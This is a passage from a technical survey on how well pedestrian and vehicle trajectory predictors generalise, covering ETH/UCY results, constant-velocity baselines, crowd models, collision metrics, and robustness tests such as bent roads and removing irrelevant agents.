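Other results suggest that a change of viewpoint is not always so damaging. Westny and colleagues found that several drone datasets, including inD, openDD, SinD and INTERACTION, are close to nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo by their measure. Lu and colleagues trained GNeVA on either INTERACTION, recorded by drones, or the first Argoverse dataset, recorded by cars, and tested it on the other. Its minFDE₆ over 3 seconds was higher than that of a version trained on the test dataset, by 42% on INTERACTION and by 26% on Argoverse (1.34 metres compared with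 1.06).

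## Tests on pedestrians, from quiet streets to dense crowds

A pedestrian can stop within a step or turn on the spot, and in most public recordings has no lane to follow. Results for vehicles are therefore a poor guide to how reliable pedestrian forecasts are. Westny and colleagues developed a measure by which the pedestrian datasets differ greatly from nearly all the others. Some predictors trained on highway data had low errors on the pedestrian datasets, but this may only be because pedestrians move slowly and so stay close to the best of six predicted paths.

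### The ETH/UCY test

The standard pedestrian benchmark, ETH/UCY, dates from 2007 and 2009. It has five scenes from campuses and pedestrian zones: ETH and Hotel in Switzerland, and Univ, Zara1 and Zara2 in Cyprus. The test works as follows:

1. Cut each person's path into windows of 20 positions, 0.4 seconds apart. The first eight positions (3.2 seconds) are the input, and the other twelve (4.8 seconds) are the future to forecast.
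2. Train the network on four of the scenes.
3. Test it on the fifth, usually scoring the best of 20 forecasts for each person.
4. Repeat until every scene has been the test scene, then average the five scores.

*ViTE* (2025) presents a strong recent network that models both the direct influence of a person's neighbours and indirect influences that pass through several people. The table gives the network's errors, along with each scene's size and average density from *Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities* (Korbmacher, Dang and Tordeux, 2023).

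| Test scene | Pedestrians | People per m² | minADE₂₀ | minFDE₂₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 365 | 0.14 | 0.35 m | 0.49 m |
| Hotel | 420 | 0.13 | 0.11 m | 0.17 m |
| Univ | 434 | 0.38 | 0.23 m | 0.42 m |
| Zara1 | 148 | 0.21 | 0.18 m | 0.30 m |
| Zara2 | 204 | 0.27 | 0.13 m | 0.22 m |
| Average | | | 0.20 m | 0.32 m |

The final error in ETH is almost three times that in Hotel, although the two scenes have nearly the same density. Korbmacher and colleagues found that people in ETH deviate most from constant speed and direction, which probably explains much of the difference.

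*ART* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same averages for a newer network, while MemoNet, from 2022, scored 0.21 and 0.35 metres. Errors now differ far more between scenes than between leading networks.

### Whether five scenes can measure generalisation

Researchers often treat ETH/UCY as a test of generalisation because the test scene is absent from the training data. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026), for example, uses it to test transfer to unfamiliar data, and splits each dataset 70/30 for tests in which training and test conditions should match. A change of location can expose a weak predictor, as the Hotel scene did for several early networks.

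But the five scenes are very alike. Westny and colleagues' divergence, which was 58 between two German motorway datasets, is below 2 for training on one of these scenes and testing on another. The exception is training on ETH, which gives values between 21 and 26. The divergence is below 2 when ETH is the test scene, so the high errors there probably come from motion that is hard to forecast rather than motion that is missing from the other scenes.

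Zara1 and Zara2 may not be separate places. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* treats them as one scene. If they show the same street, a network tested on one has already been trained on data from that street through the other.

The sample is also small. *MGTraj* (2025) counts 1,536 pedestrians in all five scenes, and Schöller and colleagues count 1,950. The number of test cases is much larger, but only because the windows overlap. A person who stays in view for 20 seconds has 50 recorded positions. If each window of 20 positions starts one step after the last, that person supplies 31 windows, which aren't independent tests. Zara1 has only 148 people, so a few who behave unusually can shift the score by more than the centimetre that separates MemoNet from its successors.

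Finally, the recorded future paths are public, and researchers have compared networks on the same five scenes for a decade. Even if nobody trains on the test scene, designs that happen to suit these scenes are more likely to get published. Good results on ETH/UCY are therefore reasonable evidence that a predictor trained on one walkway can work on a similar one, but they can't support claims about crowds, road crossings or pedestrians in other countries.

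### When constant velocity beat the networks

In 2019, Schöller and colleagues compared the constant-velocity baseline with four leading networks on ETH/UCY. The baseline was more accurate than the two networks that make a single forecast, RED and SR-LSTM. It had an average ADE of 0.39 metres and an FDE of 0.83, against 0.44 and 0.91 for RED and 0.45 and 0.94 for SR-LSTM.

The other two networks, Social GAN and SoPhie, generate 20 varied forecasts. To compete with them, Schöller and colleagues made 20 copies of the constant-velocity forecast and turned each by a random angle, typically up to about 25 degrees either way. These straight-line forecasts had an average minFDE of 0.56 metres, compared with 0.60 for Social GAN and 1.15 for SoPhie. The table gives FDE in metres for each scene, with ViTE added for comparison.

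| Test scene | Constant velocity | RED | Constant velocity, best of 20 | Social GAN, best of 20 | ViTE, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 1.15 | 1.14 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.49 |
| Hotel | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| Univ | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Zara1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Zara2 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

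The results varied between scenes, which the averages don't show. RED matched constant velocity almost exactly in four scenes and did worse only in Hotel. Social GAN clearly beat the fan of straight lines in the three Cypriot scenes but did worse in the two Swiss ones. The results mainly showed that what the networks had learned could fail in a new place, not that they had learned nothing.

Schöller and colleagues offer several explanations, the simplest being that most people walk nearly straight, so a network has little to improve on. A constant-acceleration forecast, which extrapolates changes in speed, did much worse, with an average FDE of 2.11 metres.

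Another is the networks' learned bias towards sideways movement, which is rare in Hotel. When Schöller and colleagues trained RED on absolute positions, its FDE in Hotel was 2.80 metres. Training it on relative motion instead reduced the error to 0.92, and also rotating the training paths at random reduced it to 0.56, close to the constant-velocity baseline's 0.51. Averaged over all five scenes, the rotated version still had an FDE of 0.86 metres, slightly worse than the baseline.

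They also tested whether the extra information given to networks helps them predict paths. When they cut RED's input from the full history to only the latest step, its ADE went from 0.41 to 0.40 metres. Adding the past motion of the 12 nearest neighbours raised it to 0.45. With the neighbours' true future paths, which no real system could have, it was still 0.44. They concluded that interactions between pedestrians are either too complex to predict or too weak to affect most paths.

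That conclusion is too broad. The experiment tested two fairly simple networks that received the neighbours' positions as a plain list, in scenes where people have plenty of room. It shows that these networks couldn't use the information, but leaves open whether better ones could.

### What later networks have changed

Later networks do make some use of neighbours. Removing both of ViTE's interaction modules raised its minADE₂₀ from 0.20 to 0.25 metres and its minFDE₂₀ from 0.32 to 0.38. When Li and colleagues kept the neighbours but gave them random weights, the errors rose to 0.23 and 0.37. Modelling interactions well therefore reduced the errors by a few centimetres in these uncrowded scenes. The network did best when it ignored the least relevant neighbours, and keeping nearly all of them made the forecasts worse, which fits Schöller and colleagues' finding that information about neighbours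 can act as noise.

ViTE beats the fan of straight lines in every scene. Most of its gain over Social GAN comes from ETH and Hotel, the scenes where learned patterns had hurt accuracy most. But part of its lead over the fan comes from the baseline's design. The 20 straight lines differ only in direction, so all of them are wrong if someone stops, while a network can include a forecast that slows down.

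The size of the lead also depends on how researchers prepare the data. *TrajEvo* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports an average FDE of 1.15 metres for constant velocity, compared with 0.83 in Schöller and colleagues' paper. In the ETH scene the figures are 2.24 and 1.15. Schöller and colleagues included people who left the scene early, with as few as two future positions to score, which would lower the average error because shorter forecasts have smaller errors. But this would affect all five scenes, so it doesn't explain why the gap is so large in ETH. Comparisons between a new network and constant velocity are more reliable when both are run on the same prepared data than when the baseline's score is copied from an older paper.

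Networks' progress is less clear when they make only one forecast. *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* reports an FDE of 0.51 metres, well below either figure for constant velocity. However, it also lists an older network, Social-STGCNN, at 0.44 and 0.75 metres, supposedly for single forecasts. Zhao and colleagues list the same numbers as best-of-20 scores, so the comparison may not be like for like. In the Bi-Mamba paper's examples, the network follows straight walks closely but rounds off sharp turns, a natural result of forecasting a single path.

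*Unified Pedestrian Path Prediction Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports much higher errors for single forecasts. One version of its predictor has an ADE of 0.95 metres in ETH, 0.61 in Hotel, 0.53 in Univ, 0.43 in Zara1 and 0.37 in Zara2. In every scene except Hotel, the error is within 6 centimetres of the constant-velocity error that Zhao and colleagues report. In Hotel it is almost twice as high (0.61 against 0.32). The two papers may have prepared their data differently, but the networks of 2019 also failed in Hotel, so learned habits may still be a problem.

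### How crowd models work

Long before neural networks, researchers simulated crowds with rules modelled on physics. The best known is the social force model, which Helbing and Molnár published in 1995. It treats each pedestrian as a particle with a preferred velocity. In the form that Korbmacher and colleagues use, a pedestrian's acceleration is the sum of a driving term and repulsive forces:

acceleration = (v⁰ − v) / τ + repulsion from other people + repulsion from walls

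Here v is the current velocity, v⁰ the preferred one and τ the time the pedestrian takes to adjust. With τ = 0.5 seconds, someone walking at 1.0 m/s who prefers 1.4 m/s speeds up at 0.8 m/s². The repulsion from another person at distance d is proportional to e^(−d/B). If B is 0.3 metres, the repulsion is 2.7 times as strong at 0.3 metres as at 0.6 metres. To make a forecast, the model computes these forces for everyone, moves everyone forward by a small time step and repeats the calculation.

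Korbmacher and Tordeux (2021), in *Review of Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods*, note the objection to force-based models that forces suit objects with inertia, and a walker has very little. Other models therefore set a velocity directly. One of these, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), assumes that everyone nearby keeps their present velocity for a short time. It rules out every velocity that would lead to a collision and selects the remaining velocity closest to the one the pedestrian prefers. In a packed crowd, this may leave almost no velocities to choose from, and the simulated pedestrians freeze.

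Both models have only a few parameters, each with a physical meaning, so a researcher can see what an adjustment does. They can also reproduce large-scale patterns such as the lanes that form when two streams of people meet. Korbmacher and Tordeux doubted whether such models were still worth using for short-term forecasts of individual paths, because networks had become so accurate. But nearly all the evidence for that accuracy came from uncrowded scenes.

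### Learned predictors in dense crowds

Korbmacher and colleagues tested whether the networks keep their advantage in a crowd. They used the five ETH/UCY scenes and six laboratory runs from Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, in which people walked in both directions along a corridor 4 metres wide. The average density rose from 0.38 people per square metre in the first run to 3.0 in the last, where people's centres were about 60 centimetres apart.

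The study compared five methods: constant velocity, the social force model, ORCA, an LSTM (a network that processes a sequence one step at a time) given only the pedestrian's own past, and Social LSTM, which is also given information about neighbours. It fitted every method except constant velocity to 70% of each dataset and kept 15% for testing, with forecasts 1.2 and 4.8 seconds ahead.

The networks had lower ADE than both crowd models in all the dense runs and in nearly all the ETH/UCY scenes. In the dense runs, though, the simpler LSTM was more accurate than Social LSTM, whose error tended to rise with density. Forecasting in a crowd requires identifying which of the many people nearby matter, and Social LSTM apparently did this badly.

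The ADE of the constant-velocity model fell as the corridor filled up, because people in a crowd walk more slowly and every forecast stays closer to the truth. But smaller errors also matter in a crowd, so the lower ADE hardly means that people there are easier to forecast in any useful sense. If two people, each 40 centimetres wide, have their centres 60 centimetres apart, the gap between them is 20 centimetres. An error of 10 centimetres in each forecast, towards the other person, is enough to make the forecasts touch.

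Korbmacher and colleagues' results on ETH/UCY seem to contradict those of Schöller and colleagues, because the constant-velocity error at 4.8 seconds was nearly double that of the other methods. A likely reason is that Korbmacher and colleagues trained and tested their networks in the same scene, where it helps to have learned that people in Hotel walk up and down the picture. The same kind of learning was a handicap in Schöller and colleagues' test. A delivery robot that stays on one campus could benefit from learning the local walking patterns, but a car that drives across a city can't rely on them.

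The same division limits what the study can show about transfer. All the networks had trained on people walking in the same corridor at the same density, so they probably did better than a network trained only on quiet streets would have.

### Forecasts that collide

The networks had low ADE but still forecast that people would walk through one another. Korbmacher and colleagues first counted collisions with an existing metric, in which two people collide if circles drawn around them overlap at any moment of the forecast. They used circles with radii of 10 and 20 centimetres.

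Both networks produced many more collisions than the crowd models or the recorded paths, especially in dense scenes. Constant velocity produced the most. The networks put people near their true positions but sometimes on top of one another. ORCA is designed to prevent collisions and produced none, but at high density its 4.8-second forecasts were often far from the true positions. The social force model came closest to the collision rate in the recordings. No method did well on both position accuracy and collisions.

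The recorded paths also contained some "collisions", which shows a flaw in the metric. Friends walking shoulder to shoulder can be close enough for their circles to overlap. In the densest runs, circles with a radius of 20 centimetres often overlapped, because people turn their shoulders and a circle is a poor model of a body. The metric also gives a brush of shoulders the same weight as a head-on crash.

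Korbmacher and colleagues therefore proposed a metric based on time to collision. If x is the position of one person relative to the other, v their current relative velocity and R the radius of each, the time to collision is the smallest positive t that satisfies

|x + v t| = 2R

If two people 4 metres apart walk straight at each other, each at 1.2 m/s, the 3.6-metre gap between their circles closes in 1.5 seconds. Two friends walking in step never get closer, so their time to collision is infinite, or zero if their circles already overlap. For each person and time step, the metric takes the shortest time to collision with anyone else and caps it at 12 seconds. It then averages these times and inverts the average, so a higher score means shorter times to collision.

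The scores changed much less with the choice of radius, but the ranking stayed similar. The crowd models did better than the networks, and in some dense runs Social LSTM did worse than constant velocity. The lowest score isn't necessarily the most realistic, since real people also head towards one another before they step aside. Comparing the models' scores with the score of the recorded paths is more informative, and ORCA came closest to the recorded score in the ETH/UCY scenes.

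The metric can also be used in training. Korbmacher and colleagues added a penalty to Social LSTM's training objective that grows as the forecast time to collision gets shorter. This halved collisions in the uncrowded scenes without raising ADE, and in the dense scenes it cut collisions by 20% and slightly lowered ADE. Without the penalty, Social LSTM had evidently failed to learn something about avoidance that could also have reduced its distance errors. The smaller reduction in collisions in crowds suggests that a penalty alone won't make dense forecasts physically possible.

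This is a mild form of what Korbmacher and Tordeux call the hybrid approach. Some hybrids build elements of a crowd model into a network, and others use a network to set the crowd model's parameters. They considered both promising, mainly because a network on its own is hard to interpret and depends on its training conditions.

### Transfer between pedestrian datasets

Testing a predictor on a pedestrian dataset it wasn't trained on is harder than testing it on a new scene within ETH/UCY. Zhao and colleagues ran this harder test with rules written by a language model. The language model starts from simple rules such as constant velocity and writes variations on them as short programs. A search procedure scores these programs on the training scenes, and the language model then combines and edits the better ones. It bases its edits on statistics showing how often each of a program's 20 forecasts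 was the closest to the actual path. In one case, it inferred from these statistics that at least one forecast should continue the present motion.

On ETH/UCY, the evolved rules had an average minFDE₂₀ of 0.71 metres, better than every hand-written rule in the comparison but more than twice the best network's 0.32. When Zhao and colleagues moved the methods to the Stanford Drone Dataset, recorded on a university campus, the evolved rules beat all three networks tested there, including MoFlow, the best on ETH/UCY. Rankings on ETH/UCY therefore predicted rankings on the Stanford data poorly, even though both datasets consist largely of people walking in the open.

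Timing can cause transfer failures too. Networks usually receive positions at a fixed interval. If a network trained on positions 0.2 seconds apart receives positions 0.4 seconds apart, a walker covers twice the usual distance between positions and looks like a runner. Gao, Luan and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *OmniTraj* with recordings of basketball games. They trained on positions 0.2 and 0.4 seconds apart and tested on positions 1 second apart, so that only the timing was new. Giving the network the frame rate cut its minFDE₂₀ from 2.49 to 1.22 metres, but supplying it as an extra input element cut the error only to 2.36 metres.

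They then trained OmniTraj, a network meant for any setting, on ten datasets. These include recordings of people around a mobile robot (JRDB), simulated crowds, ball games and pedestrians from three driving datasets. Without further training, they tested it on two datasets they had held back, Stanford Drone and Trajnet++. The table gives ADE in metres.

| Network | Stanford Drone | Trajnet++ |
|---|---|---|
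| Multi-Transmotion, an earlier general network | 3.58 | 3.40 |
| OmniTraj, trained on paths only | 1.91 | 1.57 |
| OmniTraj, trained on paths, body poses and outlines | 0.93 | 1.01 |

These are reductions of 74% and 70%, but Multi-Transmotion assumes a fixed frame rate, so part of the gain comes from correcting a timing mismatch rather than from better modelling of how people walk. The comparison also leaves out constant velocity, which needs no training and had an ADE of about 0.4 to 0.5 metres on ETH/UCY. The datasets differ, so this doesn't show that constant velocity would beat OmniTraj, but a zero-shot error near 1 metre makes the comparison worth running.

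OmniTraj does adapt quickly. After fine-tuning on two samples from a new dataset, it had a lower error than Multi-Transmotion after fine-tuning on 200.

*Schrödinger's Cat* (2026) presents a more general model, GARFIELD, which represents how any element of a scene might move and was never trained specifically to forecast pedestrians. Its zero-shot errors on the five ETH/UCY scenes average 0.67 metres for ADE and 1.21 for FDE, slightly worse than Zhao and colleagues' constant-velocity figures of 0.52 and 1.15. On Stanford Drone, it does impressively for a model with no training in the task, performing about as well as Social LSTM, a network from 2016.

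### Pedestrians near roads

City-driving datasets also contain pedestrians, but the evidence on how well pedestrian forecasts transfer to other datasets is mixed. Models moved between Waymo and Argoverse 2 lost less accuracy on pedestrians than on vehicles, but models moved from Waymo to HetroD lost a great deal of accuracy on pedestrians.

A pedestrian near a road may also step out from behind a parked van, leaving the predictor little history. Gao and colleagues simulated this on nuScenes by giving the networks only the last two observed positions. The ADE of Social-Transmotion, a network trained for nuScenes, rose by 57%, from 0.69 to 1.08 metres. OmniTraj's rose by 11%, from 0.66 to 0.73 metres. OmniTraj's training data included nuScenes, so this experiment doesn't test how it handles unfamiliar streets.

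The small loss fits Schöller and colleagues' finding that the latest step contains most of the useful information. Social-Transmotion's larger loss may come mainly from an input length it wasn't trained for. The test is also easier than forecasting on a real street, because the positions come from a labelled dataset. With live sensor data, the first two detections of a half-hidden person could easily give a wrong speed or direction.

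At a crossing, a predictor trained on ETH/UCY lacks context and relevant training examples as well as history. The dataset has no map, so the network gets no information about the kerb, the crosswalk or the traffic light. It also has no vehicle tracks, so a car braking 20 metres away has no effect on the forecast. The recordings come from campuses and pedestrian zones, so they contain little of the behaviour that matters most at a road, such as stopping at the kerb, waiting for a gap and hurrying across.

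Suppose a woman is 1 metre from the kerb, walking towards the road at 1.4 m/s. If she keeps going, after 4.8 seconds she will have moved 6.7 metres and will probably be on the far side of a two-lane street. If she waits at the kerb, she will have moved 1 metre. Her previous 3.2 seconds of motion may be identical in both cases, which leaves only the traffic and the signal to distinguish them. A constant-velocity model always predicts that she will walk into the road. A network trained on crowds might include both outcomes among its 20 guesses and get a good minFDE, but it has no basis for judging which is more likely.

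A city-driving predictor such as QCNet receives crosswalks and vehicle tracks, so it can learn how they affect pedestrians. Schöller and colleagues thought that interactions between pedestrians and vehicles might be much more predictable than those between pedestrians, because vehicles move in highly structured surroundings. If so, the success of constant velocity on walkways is no reason to expect it to work as well at a kerb, where the extra information is more useful and a wrong forecast is more dangerous.

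## Experiments that change one part of the scene

When a predictor trained in Boston does badly in Singapore, the roads, the drivers and the sightlines have all changed at once, so it is impossible to tell from the score which of them caused the errors. Some researchers therefore alter one thing in a recorded scene and compare the forecasts before and after. *Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) separates natural changes, which respect physics and normal driving, from adversarial ones, which an attacker would choose to make the forecast as bad as possible.

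### Bending the road

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, bent the roads in scenes from the first Argoverse dataset. They turned each scene so that the vehicle of interest drove along the x-axis, then shifted every map point sideways:

(x, y) → (x, y + f(x − b))

The function f is zero for negative values, so with b = 5 the road stays as it was for the first 5 metres. The recorded vehicles move with the road. Bahari and colleagues used three shapes for f:

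- Smooth turn: f(x) = a·xⁿ for the first L metres, then a straight line in the direction reached. With a = 0.002, n = 3 and L = 10, the road turns by 31 degrees within 10 metres.
- Double turn: a smooth turn followed by its opposite. If the second starts 10 metres after the first, the road ends up parallel to its old course and 6 metres to the side.
- Ripple: f(x) = c[1 − cos(2πkx)]. With c = 6 and k = 0.017, the road swings 12 metres to one side and back every 59 metres.

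The edited road must also be drivable. The highest speed at which a vehicle can take a bend of radius R is v = √(μgR), where g is gravity and μ is the friction between tyre and road, set at 0.7. The smooth turn above has a radius of about 13 metres at its tightest, so the limit is 34 km/h. If the recorded vehicle was going faster than the limit, Bahari and colleagues slowed down its past trajectory.

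For each scene and predictor, they tried a range of bends and kept the one that put the largest share of the forecast off the road. In *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a newer network, HPTR, on 100 scenes from Argoverse 2. The table gives the percentage of forecasts with at least one point off the road.

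| Predictor | Original road | Smooth turn | Double turn | Ripple | All three shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2 | 77 | 76 | 80 | 82 |
| WIMP | 1 | 46 | 50 | 58 | 63 |
| LaneGCN | 1 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 66 |
| Lane-following rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HPTR | 1.5 | 29.5 | 51.5 | 61 | 66 |
| HPTR with road boundaries | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |

The lane-following rule steers a simulated car along the middle of the lane. The car never left the road, so the bends were drivable. The identical 66% figures for LaneGCN and HPTR are a coincidence, since the two tests used different scenes and forecast horizons (3 and 6 seconds).

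These rates are for the worst bend in a set, so they don't estimate how often a predictor fails on an ordinary winding road. LaneGCN left the road in 8% of cases with the weakest bends and in 35% with bends a third as strong as the maximum. For a smooth turn of the dimensions given above, the weakest setting bends the road by about 6 degrees and the strongest by about 42.

Rahimi and Alahi (2024), in *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, averaged over bends of different shapes and strengths instead of picking the worst case, and still found that forecasts went further off the road when it was bent. They added up how far the points of each forecast strayed beyond the drivable area. On Argoverse 2, bending the road raised this total from 0.68 to 4.16 for Wayformer and from 0.30 to 1.19 for the much smaller AutoBot. On nuScenes, it rose from 2.73 to 8.89 for Wayformer and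 from 1.93 to 4.69 for AutoBot.

Bahari and colleagues checked whether roads like those in their edited scenes exist. They took 20,000 random map squares, each 200 metres across, from each of four places: New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico. They searched these for the closest matches to the edited scenes and ran LaneGCN on the matches. It predicted paths that left the road in examples from all four places. These examples show that comparable roads exist, but the paper gives no failure rate for them. The maps contain no traffic, so the vehicle's past motion can't have come from the same street.

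Bahari and colleagues suspect that the networks rely on the vehicle's history where a driver would look at the road. In most training scenes, the last 2 seconds already reveal the path, because a car in a bend is turning and a car on a straight road usually carries on. In the edited scenes, the bend starts after the history ends, so only the map shows it. The network appears to have learned to continue the present motion and correct it only modestly for the map. *Path Diffuser* (2025), which presents a traffic simulator, supports this reading with its report that rival models often defaulted to straight paths when the map changed.

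Two methods reduce off-road forecasts by using the road's shape to represent motion. *Stay on Track* (2023) describes motion by distance along the lane and offset from its centre, so a bent road is straight in the network's input. This cut off-road forecasts on bent roads by over 90% but slightly reduced accuracy on the original ones. Abouelazm and colleagues build each forecast as a weighted mix of the road's left and right edges. Their 1% off-road rate therefore results from how the forecasts are built and is little evidence of what the network has learned. Their method also raised minFDE₆ from 1.71 to 1.82 metres on ordinary scenes. Both methods need an accurate map.

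A penalty on off-road forecasts can train a network to avoid them, but the benefit has differed between datasets. Rahimi and Alahi's penalty cut Wayformer's total on bent roads from 4.16 to 1.69 on Argoverse 2, but only from 8.89 to 7.41 on nuScenes.

### Removing irrelevant neighbours

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tests whether forecasts depend on agents that don't influence the driver, such as cars parked behind a fence. Five labellers watched each 20-second recording of the Waymo validation scenes and marked every agent that influenced the car carrying the sensors. An agent counted as irrelevant only if none of the five had marked it. On average, 13% of the agents in a scene were relevant.

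Roelofs and colleagues then deleted agents and forecast the path of the recording car. If the deleted agents really were irrelevant, the car would have driven the same way without them, and the forecast should stay put. They measured the average size of the change in each case, ignoring its direction:

mean of |minADE after deletion − minADE before|

In the CausalAgents study, removing all irrelevant agents changed the minADE of individual forecasts, and the average size of the change was between 25% and 38% of the original minADE for the six networks tested. This figure counts improvements as well as losses of accuracy. For MultiPath++, one of the six, 43% of forecasts got better, so the average minADE rose only 5%, from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. Most forecasts hardly moved, but a small share moved by more than a metre, in the worst cases by up to 8 metres. In one of these, the network no longer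 predicted the right turn that the car actually made.

Roelofs and colleagues found that the networks' forecasts were more sensitive to relevant agents than to irrelevant ones. Deleting the relevant agents changed minADE by 0.145 metres on average, while deleting the same number of irrelevant agents changed it by 0.051 metres. But deleting all the irrelevant agents changed it by 0.131 metres, almost as much as deleting the relevant ones.

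They offer several explanations. Scenes with very few agents are rare in the training data, so an emptied scene is unlike most of what the networks were trained on. The networks may also have learned accidental patterns, such as the number of cars in a distant car park. The most interesting suggestion is that the networks partly use the other vehicles to work out where the road runs. In some cases the forecast broke the road rules on the map after the surrounding cars were removed, even though the map was still provided. Rows of parked and moving cars usually show where the road runs, so this shortcut works well unless the street is empty.

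In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) repeated the deletions on two later networks, MTR and EDA, trained on a fifth of the Waymo data. Removing the irrelevant agents changed minADE by 12.7% for MTR and 17.0% for EDA, while removing the relevant ones changed it by 61.7% and 72.7%. This looks like progress over the earlier networks, but the two studies trained their networks differently, so the percentages may not be strictly comparable.

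Jost and colleagues also estimated each neighbour's Shapley value, which is the average change in error from adding that neighbour to every possible subset of the others. They then ran the networks with all neighbours, with only those that lowered the error on average, and with none. The table gives minADE in metres.

| Predictor and dataset | All neighbours | Helpful ones only | None |
|---|---|---|---|
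| QEANet, nuScenes (K = 5) | 1.203 | 1.106 | 1.317 |
| LAformer, nuScenes (K = 5) | 1.604 | 1.560 | 1.913 |
| MTR, Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA, Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop, Waymo, pairs of agents | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

Jost and colleagues conclude that many neighbours make forecasts worse, often cancelling out the benefit from the useful few. The QEANet figures fit that conclusion, but for MTR and EDA the unhelpful neighbours raise the error by less than 1%, while removing all neighbours raises it by at least 25%. The middle column is also hard to interpret, because the researchers used the true future to decide which neighbours had helped. Even if every neighbour changed the forecast at random, keeping only those that happened to improve it would lower the error.

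In a more telling test, they trained QEANet five times on the same data with different random starting points and checked whether the five copies benefited from the same neighbours. Agreement was close to chance. With MTR, the agents that the human labellers had marked as relevant were only slightly more likely than the rest to improve the forecast. A network that had learned whom drivers watch would benefit from the same neighbours in every training run, so much of what these networks learn from neighbours is probably accidental correlation.

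In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) set aside the 15% of their Waymo scenes with the most irrelevant agents and deleted those agents. They trained networks on the remaining scenes and tested them on the edited ones. Compared with ordinary validation scenes, minFDE₆ rose by 21% for MTR and Wayformer, 23% for Scene Transformer and 27% for AutoBot. But it also rose by 12% for a simple network that receives only the vehicle's own history. Deleting neighbours can't affect that network, so these scenes must be harder for some other reason, which perhaps accounts for half of the rise for the other networks.

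### Traffic density and weather

The effects of rain and traffic are hard to separate in recorded data, because a wet rush hour has both. In CARLA-Round, Zhou and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA to run every combination of five weather types and five traffic densities at one roundabout, then trained three simple networks on the results. The best network, which combines a recurrent network for each vehicle's past with a graph network for its neighbours, had an overall ADE of 0.345 metres. The table gives its ADE for each weather type and each traffic density, averaged over the other factor.

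| Vehicles per hour | ADE | Weather | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.24 m | Clear, noon | 0.28 m |
| 500 | 0.28 m | Clear, sunset | 0.29 m |
| 1,000 | 0.33 m | Wet road, noon | 0.31 m |
| 1,300 | 0.41 m | Light rain | 0.34 m |
| 1,500 | 0.48 m | Hard rain | 0.42 m |

Forecast error doubled from the emptiest roundabout to the fullest, and rose fastest above 1,000 vehicles per hour, where queues begin to form. Heavy rain raised the error by 50%, but a low sun raised it by only 4%.

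The weather result is limited because the simulation represents weather through preset reductions in speed, from 5% at sunset to 20% in hard rain, while the recorded positions stay accurate to within a centimetre. The test leaves out problems such as a wet camera lens or a pedestrian hidden by spray. The increase in error is also odd, because slower cars normally produce smaller errors in metres. Slower cars might bunch up more, or the sample might be too small to trust, with 68 test trajectories across 25 combinations, an average of fewer than three each.

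The density result is more plausible. Drivers on an almost empty roundabout do little more than follow the curve, but on a full one they have to wait for gaps. A network that had learned the usual speed and curve, but no rule for accepting a gap, would show this pattern. The experiment doesn't test that explanation directly, and the gaps depend on CARLA's settings, such as following distances of 1.5 metres for aggressive drivers and 4 metres for cautious ones.

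There is some evidence that the simulation resembles real traffic. At a real roundabout from rounD, the network trained in CARLA had an ADE of 0.312 metres, compared with 0.187 metres for a version trained on 344 times as much data from rounD. But nobody has yet run the 25 combinations on a network like QCNet or MTR, and a stronger network might forecast dense traffic better.

### Shorter histories and imperfect tracks

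When Gao and colleagues cut pedestrians' histories to two positions, the loss of accuracy could have come from the missing information or from an input length the network hadn't trained on. In *TaPD*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes on Argoverse 2, where the usual input is 50 positions over 5 seconds. With all 50, minADE was 0.658 metres. When the same network received only the last 10, minADE rose 31% to 0.861. A network trained on 10-position histories had a minADE of 0.675.

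The missing 4 seconds therefore contained very little information useful for the forecast. Nearly all of the loss came from giving the network an input of unfamiliar length. It appears to have learned to interpret motion only from histories of the length used in training. *Recover to Predict* (2026) describes the same sensitivity to mismatched lengths in existing predictors. This failure is relatively easy to fix, because developers can train a network on histories of varying length, as in *SHARP* (2026). The average may still hide cases in which the earlier seconds matter, such as a car that began to slow 3 seconds ago.

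Noise in the input positions seemed to do almost no harm in one experiment on nuScenes. When Jost and colleagues added random errors to the positions, minADE₁₀ changed by 0.75% for QEANet and 1.06% for LAformer. Doubling the noise roughly doubled the changes, to 1.48% and 2.06%.

These errors were Gaussian noise, a convenient choice that makes the test too easy. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, point out that a real tracker's error at one moment tends to persist into the next, partly because the tracker smooths its own output. They imitate this with a process in which each error n is what remains of the last one plus a new disturbance:

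n(t + Δt) = n(t) − θ n(t) Δt + σ √Δt ξ

Here θ sets how quickly old errors fade, σ sets the size of the new disturbance and ξ is a random number. A network can average out independent errors because they jump back and forth, but a persistent error looks like motion. If a tracked position drifts sideways by 2 centimetres every tenth of a second, the car seems to move sideways at 0.2 metres per second, and a forecast that continues this motion is 1.2 metres off after 6 seconds.

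Trackers also lose agents or swap their identities, so one history contains pieces of two agents' paths. *HiMAP* (2026) notes that most trackers score below 72% on IDF1, which measures how consistently they keep identities, and that nearly all forecasting methods still assume reliable tracking.

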